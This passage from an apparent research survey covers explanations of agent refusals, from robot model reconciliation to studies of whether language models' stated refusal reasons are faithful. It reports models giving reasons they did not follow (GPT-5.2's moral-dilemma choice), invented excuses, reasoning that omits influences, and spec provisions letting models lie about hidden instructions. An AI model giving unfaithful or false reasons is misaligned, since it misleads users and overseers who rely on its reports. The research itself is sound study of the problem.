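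d(π<sub>H(R)</sub>, π<sub>R</sub>) < ε and d(π<sub>R(H)</sub>, π<sub>H</sub>) < ε,

where π<sub>R</sub> is the robot's policy, π<sub>H(R)</sub> is what the person expects it to be, π<sub>H</sub> is the person's policy, π<sub>R(H)</sub> is what the robot expects that to be, and d measures how far apart two policies are.

A conversation begins when the person interrupts, or when the robot asks why the person did something it didn't predict. A language model works out what fact is missing and whether the robot or the person lacks it. If the robot lacks it, a language model adds it to the robot's planning model. If the person lacks it, the robot explains it and asks them to repeat it back. Moorman and colleagues propose to test this with people who plan a dinner party with a robot, but they report no results.

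Their test for success requires each side to predict what the other will do, but not to agree. Suppose the resident correctly expects the robot to refuse, and the robot correctly expects her to go out alone. Both conditions hold, even though she is on the ice without help. The framework assumes that some shared understanding would let both sides complete the task to their satisfaction. This assumption is reasonable for a dinner party, but it excludes cases in which the two sides' preferences conflict.

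Besch and colleagues did test a working system, the wheelchair-mounted arm described earlier. It has no stored model of the user and infers what they believe from each question. It can find that there is no mismatch, for example when someone asks why the robot can't pick up an apple that it can in fact pick up.

The researchers tested the system on 40 episodes in a simulated copy of the robot, and ran each one three times.

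| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the robot's record of the scene | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which precondition is missing | 11 | 78.79% |
| The same, with a list explaining unusual names | 11 | 92.42% |
| Suggest how to find a missing object | 16 | 78.12% |

Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. A model that saw only the camera image, without the robot's records, did considerably worse on every task, which suggests that the explanations drew on the records and weren't just plausible guesses. One author and the language model itself graded the answers, and the table gives their average grades. The two agreed closely, but a model may miss its own errors, and an independent grader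 would have been better.

As in the drawer example, the system takes the user's word about whether something is open or closed. When someone insists that a mug is on the table, it first looks for the mug in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the mug anyway and asks the user to guide the arm to it. In a trial with the real robot, grasping a cup and grasping a thermos bottle were blocked at first but became possible after such corrections.

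The user's account of what is in the scene overrides the robot's. However, the user can't teach the robot new skills or new kinds of object, which usually takes an expert. Besch and colleagues leave mismatched goals to future work. The experimenters gave the commands themselves, so it is unclear whether the people who need such a robot would notice and correct its mistakes.

### The designer behind the decision

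A designer or manager decided that the robot in the care home should count a fall as 400 points, and a resident who wants to dispute the figure has to know that. Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, argues that an explanation can deceive people, even unintentionally, if it covers only the agent's reasons. For example, a shopping system may explain that it recommends products similar to those a customer likes, without mentioning that its designer wants the customer to spend more.

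Caglar's main example is a robot that has to reach a flag by the shortest route. Its designer wants it to pass some advertisements, so the designer has made it too wide for a gap between some boxes and turned it to face the ads at the start. The standard explanation is that the robot is too wide for the gap, which is true, and its route is the best one available. Caglar's explanation also shows that every best route in this setup passes the ads, and identifies something the designer could have arranged differently so that a best route would avoid them. Because a designer may prefer to hide such facts, Caglar expects this kind of explanation to come from an independent tool, which would have to infer the designer's goal or start from a guess about it.

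In the user study, 120 people recruited online helped robots choose routes in six scenarios. In each, the robot recommended a route past ads. Participants received a fixed payment, so watching ads took up their time without earning them more. One group received no explanations, another heard the robot's reasons, and a third heard both the robot's and the designer's reasons.

| | No explanation | Robot's reasons | Robot's and designer's reasons |
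|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Trust in the designer (0 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Chose the ad-free route when there were two options | Between the other two groups | 55.8% | 18.3% |

People who knew the designer wanted them to see ads trusted the designer more and avoided the ads less. Judging by their comments, this may be because they understood the designer's aim and some treated it as an instruction. One wrote that choosing another route might mean "failing the brief". Caglar thinks the ads, at a few seconds each, were too small an inconvenience to make participants resist. The result may not hold when more is at stake. Even so, it shows that people can go along with a goal simply because someone has explained it to them, so their compliance is poor evidence that they share it.

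Naming the designer also lets people question the rule itself. The care home may have banned outdoor use because it wrongly believed that the robot couldn't detect ice. The robot would then follow the rule correctly and explain it faithfully, even though the rule was based on a mistake. Someone would have to correct the care home's belief about the robot, since the resident couldn't fix the problem by correcting the robot's model of the path.

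### Should a correction override a refusal?

Suppose the resident replies that staff have just gritted the path. The robot's records show no grit, and it has to decide whether her word is enough.

The person often knows things that the agent can't observe. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to encode as input to a model. Even if the model is more accurate on average, the doctor should sometimes go against it. The resident also bears most of the risk, which gives her a strong claim to decide how much a fall matters. Refusals also hide the agent's mistakes. Roth and colleagues' method can correct an overestimate of falls only if there are records of walks. A robot that never goes out on cold days produces no records for those days, so its estimate could stay wrong indefinitely.

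However, a person who wants a refusal overturned has a motive to supply whatever fact will overturn it. Briggs and Scheutz persuaded their robot to walk off an edge with a promise that it didn't check. People also overrule machines when they shouldn't. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) write that operators commonly deal with conflict by ignoring the system and relying on their own judgement, which leads to errors when the system's judgement is better. The resident may also not be the only one at risk, since a carer could slip while helping her up.

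Roth and colleagues offer a possible compromise, which they call a contestable model. Anyone can challenge the model by naming a group of cases in which they think it is wrong. The model changes if the group is large enough and the data support the challenge. These requirements protect the model against false corrections, but they make it little help to a single resident on a single morning, because one case is too few to test. For the few people about whom good models still disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest a panel of experts or using the prediction most favourable to the person.

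When the disagreement is about a fact, the robot should check again before it gives in or repeats its refusal. A glance at the path would usually show whether there is grit on it. If the robot can't check, it has the strongest case for accepting her word when she alone bears the risk and the harm would be minor or reversible. A broken hip is neither, so calling a member of staff would be worth the delay here.

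A difference in values needs different treatment from a factual correction. If the resident accepts that the path is icy and wants to go anyway, the robot's record of the ice should stay as it is, and the question is whether she has the authority to decide. Slavkovik and colleagues would let her overrule a refusal that protects only her, provided that she accepts liability for the result. A system that yields only to factual corrections would give her a reason to claim that the path is gritted when she knows it isn't. If she did, the robot would take her out with a false estimate of the danger and might walk too fast.

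## Whether language models give their real reasons for refusing

The care home's robot refuses the walk because of two numbers in its model, the chance of a fall and the penalty for one. An engineer can look up both numbers and compare them with the robot's explanation. A language model has no list of facts and penalties to check. When it refuses a request, it writes the reason one small piece at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reason matches what made it refuse.

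### What stands in for the agent's model

A planner's explanation is always true according to its own model, M<sup>R</sup>, because the software takes every model update from M<sup>R</sup>. For a language model, the nearest equivalents of M<sup>R</sup> are its weights, its written rules and its context.

A language model's weights are the numbers that a company adjusts when it trains the model. Together with the text of the conversation, they determine how likely each possible reply is. They are therefore the closest match for the agent's model in model reconciliation, but they contain no readable entry such as "refuse requests for private addresses".

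People can read the written rules, but these only describe how the model should behave. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public set of rules for its models, that the models people use don't yet fully follow these rules.

The context is everything the model receives in a conversation, including instructions from the company that built the application. Anyone who can see the whole context can easily check a reason that comes from it, but users often can't see the company's instructions.

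Checking a reason against the rules or the context also fails to show whether the model acted on that reason. Suppose a model refuses to copy out a news report and cites a rule against reproducing paid articles. A reader can confirm that the rule exists and that the newspaper charges for the report. But the model may have refused because the report describes a bombing, and it might have copied out a paid article about gardening. Its explanation would then be unfaithful, even though what it said about the rule and the newspaper was true.

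Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that an ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word, because a refusal often begins with "Sorry, I can't". Any reason it gives comes after that decision. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its reply, so its decision can form during the chain of thought. Researchers can also compare the chain of thought with the reply.

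### The reasons models give

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what models write when they refuse. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and collected 3,200 responses. The requests covered 14 categories, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and specialised advice. About two thirds came from a standard test of refusals, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots.

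The researchers first classified each response as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal. They based this on what the model did, because a model may announce a refusal and then answer anyway. For each refusal, they recorded the reason.

| Reason given | How the model accounts for the refusal | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% |
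| None | It gives no substantive reason | 23% |
| Policy | Its guidelines, rules or programming don't allow it | 6% |
| Capacity | It lacks the ability, access or knowledge | 1% |

Two of the researchers independently coded 100 responses and agreed on the reason every time. They then had GPT-5.5 code all 3,200 responses. It chose the right reason for 72 of the 77 refusals in the hand-coded sample.

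The models refused in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partly in 4%. The researchers didn't code reasons for partial compliance, so the table leaves out those cases. In the remaining 2%, a separate safety filter blocked the request and returned an error, so the model could not explain the refusal.

The totals combine models that behaved very differently. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Three older models usually gave no reason, with GPT-4o omitting one in 92% of its refusals, Llama 3.1 8B in 77%, and Llama 3.1 70B in 68%. If all 16 models had refused equally often, these three would account for about 15 of the 23 percentage points in the "none" row, and the other 13 would have omitted a reason only about 10% of the time. Reasoning had no consistent effect, though it cut the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no reason from 18% to 9%.

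These labels describe how a model words its refusal, which may differ from what caused it. A company may train a model to refuse something because of a policy, and the model may then express the refusal as a moral judgement. Li and colleagues note that policy and ethical reasons overlap, since ethical values shape the policies. They classify a reason as policy if the model attributes the refusal to the company's rules, and as ethical if it attributes the refusal to the request itself.

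In model reconciliation, an agent that says "My guidelines don't allow this" corrects the person's model of the agent, and the person can look for the guideline if the company has published it. An agent that says "This would be wrong" also addresses the person's own model, because it invites them to share the judgement. But the person may disagree, and they still don't know which rule applied, if any did.

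None of the models expressed any doubt when refusing, and 90% of refusals were explicit. This may be because the researchers kept only requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. Models might give other reasons, or sound less certain, when they refuse borderline or harmless requests.

### What OpenAI asks its models to disclose

The *Model Spec* rules discussed here are those of October 2025. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

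By default, OpenAI forbids its models to make intentionally untrue statements or to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This comes close to two of the conditions for an honest explanation, that it is true and that it doesn't mislead by omission. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI counts the reply as misleading if it gives the kilometres without comment.

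A model may still keep some things private, including its hidden instructions, unpublished policies and chain of thought. OpenAI points out that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information may itself contain that information. In another example, hidden instructions forbid the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions mention it. The model should decline to answer, because denying it would be a lie and confirming it would reveal a confidential instruction.

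OpenAI also gives an example of a user who asks why the model won't write erotica. The recommended reply attributes the refusal to OpenAI's current policy, which it says may change. OpenAI rejects both a bare "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and a reply that defends the restriction as sensible. Li and colleagues found the recommended kind of reason in only 6% of refusals. However, the requests they studied were mostly more serious, and OpenAI accepts a bare refusal when a request is clearly malicious.

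When a request involves illegal acts, OpenAI allows its models to state neutral facts about the law and possible consequences, but not to judge, condescend to or shame the user. Li and colleagues found that between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, the company's models shifted from apologetic refusals towards ones that criticise the request. But they count any explicit statement that a request is illegal or harmful as criticism, so some of these replies may comply with OpenAI's rule.

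A developer can override the rule against lying with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a company wants to hide that its chatbot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When a user asks whether it does, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI warns that developers who use its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, but it does not ask the model to enforce this. A model may also lie as a last resort to protect information that its instructions explicitly mark as confidential, or when a user is clearly trying to trick it into revealing its instructions. So even a user who has read all the published rules can't be sure that a stated reason is true, because a hidden instruction may have lifted the rule against lying.

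*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. A model could do well on tests of how it words its refusals and still give reasons that did not affect its decisions.

### Withholding a reason and inventing one

Suppose a shop's chatbot has a hidden instruction not to compare the shop's prices with competitors'. A customer asks for a comparison, and the chatbot refuses because of the instruction.

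| Reply | Is it honest? |
|---|---|
| "I can't compare prices with other shops here." | Yes, though it withholds the reason |
| "The shop has asked me not to compare prices." | Yes, and it gives the reason |
| "I have no way to look up other shops' prices," when it does | No, the reason is false |
| A list of the shop's own prices, as if no others were relevant | No, it misleads by omission |

The first reply leaves the customer wondering why, but they know to look elsewhere. The third gives them a false picture of the chatbot. They might find the competitors' prices themselves and paste them into the conversation, only for the chatbot to refuse again.

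The third reply would also pass the test for a complete explanation. If the chatbot really couldn't look up the prices, it couldn't make the comparison, so the refusal would look correct in the customer's updated model. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the false excuse from the real reason. A planner rejects the excuse because it contradicts M<sup>R</sup>, but a language model has no equivalent check.

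In the taxonomy, models blamed their own limits in only 1% of refusals, so even if all of these claims were untrue, false claims of inability must be rare when the request is harmful. In another 23%, models gave no reason, so they did not give a false one. It remains unclear how many of the ethical reasons were the models' real reasons.

### Predicting the model's next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They test this in four steps:

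1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same set of records, with at most two details different.
3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the new case. It makes one prediction without seeing the explanation and another after reading it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

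If A<sub>without</sub> and A<sub>with</sub> are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the gain is

(A<sub>with</sub> − A<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>without</sub>).

The gain is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve. For example, if the second model is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the gain is 30%. A gain of 100% means the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they make the predictions less accurate.

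The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Six datasets concerned heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees who might leave their jobs. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about a vehicle that must hit one group of people or another. Five models made the predictions, and at least three of them were also among the 18. On average, explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (gains of 11% to 36.5%).

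An explanation could help because it is a sensible account of the case, even if it reveals nothing about how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
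| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently more useful to the predictors than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But another model given only the question and the answer could supply about nine tenths of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned did not depend on self-knowledge.

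Some explanations misled the predictors. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five get the new case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 13% to 15% of cases for the smallest models and 6% to 9% for the most capable ones.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Had it followed its stated principle, it would have continued in both cases, so the sex of the victims evidently affected its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

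Explanations helped least for these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Explanations of refusals may also help little, since models usually give ethical reasons for refusing. But the result may not apply to refusals, because a forced choice between two groups of pedestrians differs in many ways from a decision about whether to help someone.

Part of the shortfall comes from randomness, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. The researchers estimated the highest gain possible for a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. This limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which achieved 35.6%, and 91% for the largest Gemma 3 model, which achieved 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the gap between these results and a perfect score.

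Mayne and colleagues also point out that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning. Refusals may be different, because companies train models on how to word them. A model could learn a standard moral phrase for a category of requests and use it regardless of what prompted the refusal.

### Supplying the missing fact

When the stated reason for a decision is that something was missing, like the collateral in the loan example, one can test the reason by supplying what was missing and seeing whether the decision changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) applied this test to language models. Each model read short profiles of several films or people, chose one in answer to a question, and named something missing from the profile of one it had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again.

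In one case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked which of two films had a director who died later. It chose one film and rejected another, *The Hole in the Wall*, because that film's profile didn't mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When the added sentence was about Chilean football instead, the model kept its original choice. The date of death wasn't true of this film's director, but the test only checked whether the missing fact affected the model's choice.

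Rastogi ran this comparison in three experiments. The table shows in how many cases only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rejected candidate.

| Models | Candidates per question | Cases | Only the missing fact caused a switch | Only the irrelevant sentence did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 4 | 387 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other small models | 4 | 314 | 10 | 6 |
| The first three again | 6 | 563 | 32 | 15 |

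The ratio in the first row, 25 to 7 (about 3.6), was the only one of the three that remained statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of comparisons in the study. The other two point in the same direction, but the second experiment was too small to rule out either an effect of similar size or no effect.

With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile (36 cases) than to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned (9 cases). The rejected candidate was often the model's second choice, so a small disturbance may have been enough to change the decision. This doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of sentence, since both went into the same profile. But it means a changed decision is weak evidence for a stated reason unless the test includes an irrelevant change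 for comparison.

Supplying the missing fact usually did not change the models' choice. When the fact was a date, the models switched to the rejected candidate only about one time in ten. In the other cases, the stated reason may have been unfaithful, or the models may have had other reasons that were enough to reject the candidate.

Rastogi also found that about 32% of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact reported missing. A program could have caught these errors by comparing each complaint with the profile. Having software check reasons that refer to the context before the user sees them could therefore partly substitute for the planner's truth requirement.

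The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The method is also sensitive to how responses are read. An early version of Rastogi's software misread 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, recording a candidate the model had just rejected as its choice. The error would have made six of the study's twelve main comparisons appear significant instead of four. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

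### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Other researchers have planted a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentions it. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out part of the reason for the answer. Rastogi cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that found such omissions in models' chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, covers the same subject.

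These tests give direct evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researchers know what changed the answer. But Mayne and colleagues argue that the tests are becoming less useful, since hints rarely change newer models' answers. When a hint has no effect, a model's failure to mention it doesn't show whether the model would disclose an influence that did affect it. They quote Anthropic, Claude's developer, which wrote in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of its models' reasoning.

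Later results are more positive, but they concern whether explanations help predict a model's behavior. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's chain of thought helped predictors, as did the explanation it wrote for users. They also report that Hong and Roth (2026) found explanations helpful in a similar prediction test. Reasoning can help people predict a model in most cases and still omit an important influence in some of them.

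### Whether written reasoning affects refusals

A model could decide whether to refuse before it writes its chain of thought, in which case the reasoning would not affect the decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this in four open reasoning models with 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought, then five replies for each chain. An automatic evaluator scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

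If the model decides before it starts to reason, its decision shouldn't depend on which chain of thought comes before the reply. Suppose a request has two chains of thought, and the model always refuses after one and always complies after the other. The standard deviation of all the scores is then 0.5, but it is 0 within each chain of thought, so the written reasoning accounts for all the variation.

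All four models' scores varied much less once the researchers held the chain of thought fixed. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had the least varied scores even before this step because it refused so many of the requests. With the chain of thought fixed, its scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.003, so its decision was almost certain once it had written its reasoning. OpenAI trained it to recall written safety rules and reason about them before replying, so its chain of thought may contain the rule it is applying.

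Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked at where in the reasoning the decision forms, using 32 requests whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B tended to settle on an outcome gradually. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, often settled on one within the first few sentences. For some requests, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning consistently led to opposite outcomes.

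In that last result, the reasoning affected the decision, but apparently through small differences in wording rather than through its arguments. A refusal that cites harm could therefore mislead readers, who would reasonably expect the model to refuse whenever it recognised the harm. The evaluator also recorded only whether each reply complied, so the study shows that written reasoning influences refusals, but not that the reason in the reply matches the reasoning before it. Users may be unable to check this themselves, since OpenAI hides its models' chains of thought and shows at most a summary.

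### Testing the reason for a refusal

Only some of this research concerns refusals, and the studies of refusals did not test whether the stated reasons were real.

| Study | Decisions tested | Refusals? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Responses to harmful requests | Yes | Which reasons models state |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Responses to harmful and borderline requests | Yes | Whether written reasoning affects the outcome |
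| Mayne and colleagues | Classifications and moral dilemmas | No | Whether explanations help predict similar decisions |
| Rastogi | Choices between candidates | No | Whether supplying the missing fact changes the choice |
| Turpin and colleagues | Answers to questions | No | Whether reasoning mentions a planted influence |

Researchers could adapt the prediction test to refusals. For example, OpenAI says its models should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. Suppose a model refuses the first request, saying it "can't discuss shoplifting methods". A reader would wrongly predict that it will refuse the shop owner too. If the model instead says it "can't help someone get away with shoplifting", the reader would correctly predict that it will help the shop owner. Both reasons sound plausible, but only the second describes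 the rule the model should follow.

A test that supplies a missing fact would be harder to adapt. If a model refuses a question about medicines because it can't confirm that the user is a doctor, the user can claim to be one. The model may refuse again because it can't verify the claim, which would be consistent with its stated reason. The test therefore needs evidence that the model has good reason to accept, such as confirmation from the hospital that runs the system. Otherwise, a model that accepts every claim would look more faithful than a careful one.

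An ordinary user can run a rough version of either test by changing one detail of a request and trying again. A single attempt proves little, because replies vary even to the same request, and repeated attempts may look like trying to get around the refusal.

### How people react to the reasons

Li and colleagues summarise several studies by other researchers of how users react to refusals. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people were more frustrated by brief denials than by replies that gave information or suggested something else, and rated the denials as less useful, appropriate and relevant. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people disliked direct refusals without an explanation and preferred replies that gave safe, general information but left out details that someone could use to cause harm.

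These results fit the robot study described earlier, in which participants rarely chose a refusal with no reason. But they don't show how much people valued the reason itself. The replies people preferred in Zheng and colleagues' study also gave them part of what they asked for, which may have mattered more than any explanation. Current models also often offer help when they refuse. In Li and colleagues' data, 39% of refusals included some alternative help, and 55% offered to help with something else.

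A reason can also make a refusal more upsetting. Li and colleagues cite Ni and Yang's (2025) concern that abrupt refusals on sensitive subjects may make people feel rejected or ashamed, and they think moral criticism could have a similar effect. In their data, about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm called the request or the intention behind it wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Some refusals in other categories expressed concern in a way that implied the user was mentally ill. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% in early 2026.

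The user studies that Li and colleagues summarise measured how people felt about a refusal, not whether they could tell a real reason from an invented one, so a well-worded false excuse might have scored just as highly. A study could address this by giving people real and substituted reasons for the same refusals, as Mayne and colleagues did with their predictor models, and asking which similar requests the model would accept.

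## Why a true and minimal reason can fail the person refused

The true reason for a refusal may not help the person refused. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact alone bars admission. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the home will still disqualify it.

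The explanation is true, and it is faithful because the asset rule did produce the denial. But it would fail the test in the loan example, where an applicant supplies the missing collateral to see whether the decision changes. That test can make a faithful reason look false when a second reason is enough to uphold the decision. The explanation is still not fully honest, because the family will use it to decide what to fix, and it misleads them by leaving out the second reason.

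### Reasons and recourse

Recourse is a change the refused person could make that would get the same request granted. One of the rule systems in the paper checks software before it runs, and a developer could avoid certain denials by submitting the request as an update. That isn't recourse for a developer who wants to create something new, because an update is a different request.

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the denial of a request whatever else is true, and that would not guarantee it if any fact were removed. The family's denial has two sufficient reasons, the assets and the home, each a single fact. Arunkumar V counts an explanation as giving recourse if changing the facts it cites, and nothing else, could reverse the decision.

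Let R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>k</sub> be the sufficient reasons for a denial, and let C be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request. The explanation gives recourse exactly when C includes at least one fact from every R<sub>i</sub>. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose C includes nothing from one of the reasons. The person changes only facts in C, so every fact in that reason stays the same. Those facts guarantee a denial, so no change to C can help.
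2. Now suppose C includes a fact from every reason, but no change to C helps. The facts outside C must then guarantee the denial by themselves. Remove any that aren't needed, and what remains is a sufficient reason with no facts from C. This contradicts the assumption that C includes a fact from every reason, so some change to C must help.

The result comes from earlier work in logic, where a set that includes a member of each of several other sets is called a hitting set. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2020) uses the same relationship to compute explanations. Its algorithm returns only a proof of the decision and discards the sets of statements whose removal would leave the decision unproved. Those sets may be more useful to a refused person than the proof, because they indicate what would have to change.

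### What a minimal explanation leaves out

A complete explanation makes the denial follow from what the person believes, so it needs to give only one sufficient reason in full. But recourse requires at least one fact from every sufficient reason. Suppose the family knows what it owns but has heard of neither rule.

| What the family has learned | Does the denial look correct? | Could the family get in by changing what it has learned about? |
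|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| The asset rule | Yes | No, it still owns the home |
| The home rule | Yes | No, its assets are still too high |
| Both rules | Yes | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation is therefore one rule, and either rule is enough. The same argument applies to other denials with independent reasons. Before the explanation, the person's model of the agent doesn't fully contain any sufficient reason, because otherwise the denial would already make sense to them. The shortest complete explanation fills in only the reason that needs the fewest updates. It gives the person recourse only if the facts it cites happen to include one from each of the other reasons.

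A monotonic explanation, which has to stay complete whatever else the person learns, may do no better. The Fetch needed a second update because learning about its torso could make its plan look impossible, but if the family learns about the home rule later, the denial only looks better justified. The single rule is therefore already a minimally monotonic explanation, provided no other fact, such as an exemption, could seem to cancel it. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly noticed that when several model differences support the same step in a plan, a monotonic explanation may need to reveal only one.

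The delivery drone's refusal had only one sufficient reason, the combination of the water ban and the low battery, and changing either would have made the delivery possible. A minimal explanation had to include both, so it also gave the operator a way to change the outcome. Whether a minimal explanation does this for someone else depends on how the reasons for the refusal combine, which that person usually can't see.

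### Twenty models explain denials

Arunkumar V tested how often this problem arises in seven rule systems. Four control access to documents, code and computing resources. The other three cover US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. The paper reduces each system to between 5 and 10 facts, few enough for a program to check every combination.

In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of the denials with two or more reasons have no single reason that gives recourse. The exception is a system that controls access to code. Its reasons all involve the user's role, so an explanation that gives any one of them also includes a fact from the others. In the food assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that lead to a denial have at least two reasons. These figures count combinations, not applicants, so they don't show how common such denials are in practice.

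Twenty language models then explained a sample of 420 denials, half of which had more than one reason. The larger models explained only that half. Each model received the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote five explanations for each prompt, for a total of 141,750. The standard prompt called for two to four sentences for an audit log, and another version added an instruction to name every rule that caused the denial. A separate language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and software checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision.

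The table gives the range of recourse rates for the denials with more than one reason.

| Models | Standard prompt | Asked to name every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 Claude and GPT models | 92–99% | 96–99% |

The failure is therefore much less common in more capable models. Reasoning before answering also raised the success rates of four open models, from 40–77% to 89–99%. But all groups did worse as the number of independent reasons increased.

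| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Claude and GPT models | Average number of facts to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The last row comes from only 34 denials. For these, more reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

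The results depend on a language model's judgments of the explanations. A second model gave similar results, and a human reader agreed with the first model on 95% of a sample of 200. In most of the disagreements, the model had rated the explanation more favorably than the human had, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

### Checking the reason or checking the advice

An organisation that reviews its explanations might check only whether the stated reasons are correct. Arunkumar V measured how well different checks separate explanations that give recourse from those that don't. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table's scores are all for denials with more than one reason.

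| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Software checks whether the explanation gives a reason that the rules produced | 0.49 |
| Three language models judge whether the reasons are correct | 0.56–0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna judges whether acting on the explanation would work | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B judges the same | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B judges the same | 0.67 |

The software check scored 0.93 for small models' explanations of denials with a single reason, because a correct reason is what the person needs in that case. When a denial has several reasons, correctness barely predicts whether the advice will help. The three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings for correctness.

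A strong judge could therefore review explanations if the organisation asked it whether acting on them would work. But Qwen3.8-27B answered the same question much less accurately, and only the exact calculation revealed this. An organisation would need some cases with known answers to choose a judge. Software can calculate those answers from written eligibility rules, but a chatbot's refusals rarely come from rules it can run.

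### Asking for every reason

Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule raised the recourse rate of every open model that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. But the explanations became longer, with small models citing an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3. For 10 of the 11 small models, a larger share of those facts was irrelevant to the denial.

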